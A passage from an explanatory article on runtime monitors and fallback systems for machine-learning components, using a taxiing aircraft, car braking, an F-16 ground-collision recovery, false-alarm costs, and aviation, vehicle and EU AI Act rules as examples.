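- A vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional image processing.
- An inertial monitor calculates movement from the aircraft's acceleration.

The system uses the estimate with the highest confidence, then chooses whether to travel at normal speed, slow down or stop. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, which helps the system decide when to resume normal speed.

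The researchers tested the system with a deliberately badly trained network. In one test, they trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and in another, they trained it on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in the runs shown. Cofer's presentation shows that the design can work, but it doesn't give failure rates.

Software tools generated the program that selects a monitor and the program that chooses the response, along with proofs that both programs meet their specifications. Another tool checks the contracts between the components. These proofs don't show that the position estimates are accurate.

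The monitors are also not fully independent. The vision monitor uses camera images, as the network does, so glare could affect both. The vision estimate can reset the GPS position, and either can give the inertial monitor its starting point. A bad estimate could therefore spread to the others.

Cofer raises the more general problem of whether engineers can always define a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the network. The taxiing aircraft is a favourable case because GPS can measure the same quantity as the network, but GPS can't measure a car's distance from the next vehicle.

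### The time left after an alarm

A system can obey every safety rule at one moment and still be certain to break one a moment later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to raise the alarm while the fallback can still keep the system safe.

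In the braking example, if the alarm comes when the car is travelling at 15 m/s and the vehicle ahead is 60 m away, the car has 2.75 s before it must brake fully. On the wet road described above, it has 1.5 s. If the vehicle ahead is only 30 m away on the wet road, it is already too late for the car to stop in time.

Handing control to the driver takes longer. If the driver needs 5 s to respond, the car covers 75 m in that time and needs almost 19 m more to stop, even on a dry road. The alarm would have to come about 94 m from the vehicle ahead, which is beyond the network's range of 80 m. The car should therefore start braking before the driver takes over. It also can't safely use its estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead to decide how long to wait, because the alarm means the estimate may be wrong.

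### Systems that cannot stop

Stopping is a good fallback for a taxiing aircraft, but not for one in flight. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness during a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

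This fallback had to fly the aircraft, which is much harder than applying brakes. It could still be fairly simple because it only had to avoid the ground. A fallback for avoiding other aircraft also has to know where they are and predict how they will move. In a later project that Cofer describes, a conventional avoidance program is the alternative to the learned one, and the safety claim depends on assumptions about the other aircraft.

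Pausing is usually safe for a language model that decides refunds, because the shop can send the case to an employee as long as the monitor raises the alarm before the model issues the refund.

### Safety and availability

Every needless alarm makes the system less useful. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas, 2022) proposes three measures. *Safety gain* is the harm the monitor prevents, *residual hazard* is the harm that remains, and *availability cost* is the performance the system loses.

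Suppose that, over 1,000 hours, a monitor and fallback prevent 990 of 1,000 accidents and cause 500 needless stops. The safety gain is the 990 accidents prevented, the residual hazard is the other 10, and the loss of availability is the driving time taken up by the 500 stops.

Needless stops can also be dangerous. If 1 in 10,000 causes a rear-end collision, one needless stop an hour causes a collision every 10,000 hours. That is ten times the target accident rate, even if the monitor never misses an error. To keep these collisions to half of the target, the car could make at most one needless stop every 20 hours. The image detectors described earlier would cause far more stops than that if every flagged frame stopped the car.

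A milder first response makes a false alarm less disruptive. Cofer's system slows the aircraft before stopping it, which shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. If their estimates recover, the aircraft doesn't have to stop on the runway. Engineers can then make the monitor more sensitive, because a false alarm causes only a short delay.

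Dario and colleagues distinguish monitors that check the stated operating conditions, monitors that detect unfamiliar images and monitors that detect likely errors by the network. Using all three can catch more failures, but if each falsely flags 1% of good images and one alarm is enough to reject an image, the system could reject up to 3% of good images.

### Standards and law

Standards and laws now call for robustness and monitoring, but they leave developers to set most of the figures. Cofer's system follows ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft whose complex functions are hard to verify. The system places monitors around such a function and switches to a safe alternative when necessary. One aim of the standard is to let manufacturers update the function without having the whole aircraft recertified.

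According to Dario and colleagues, EASA's guidance calls for a stated operational design domain and out-of-distribution monitoring. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, notes that the guidance contains many other objectives that developers must meet before certification. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for AI in aviation.

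In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. It is less formal than a full international standard. Developers who follow it derive the requirements for an AI component from the vehicle's safety requirements. The specification covers safety measures during operation as well as before release.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently. It lists backup plans as one way to achieve robustness, and its security rules cover inputs designed to make a model fail. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, providers that break their obligations face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They add that the Act gives no practical guidance on auditing robustness.

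Article 15 doesn't apply directly to the braking system or the taxiing aircraft. The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws and requires future rules under those laws to take its high-risk requirements into account. For most other high-risk systems, Article 15 was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest.
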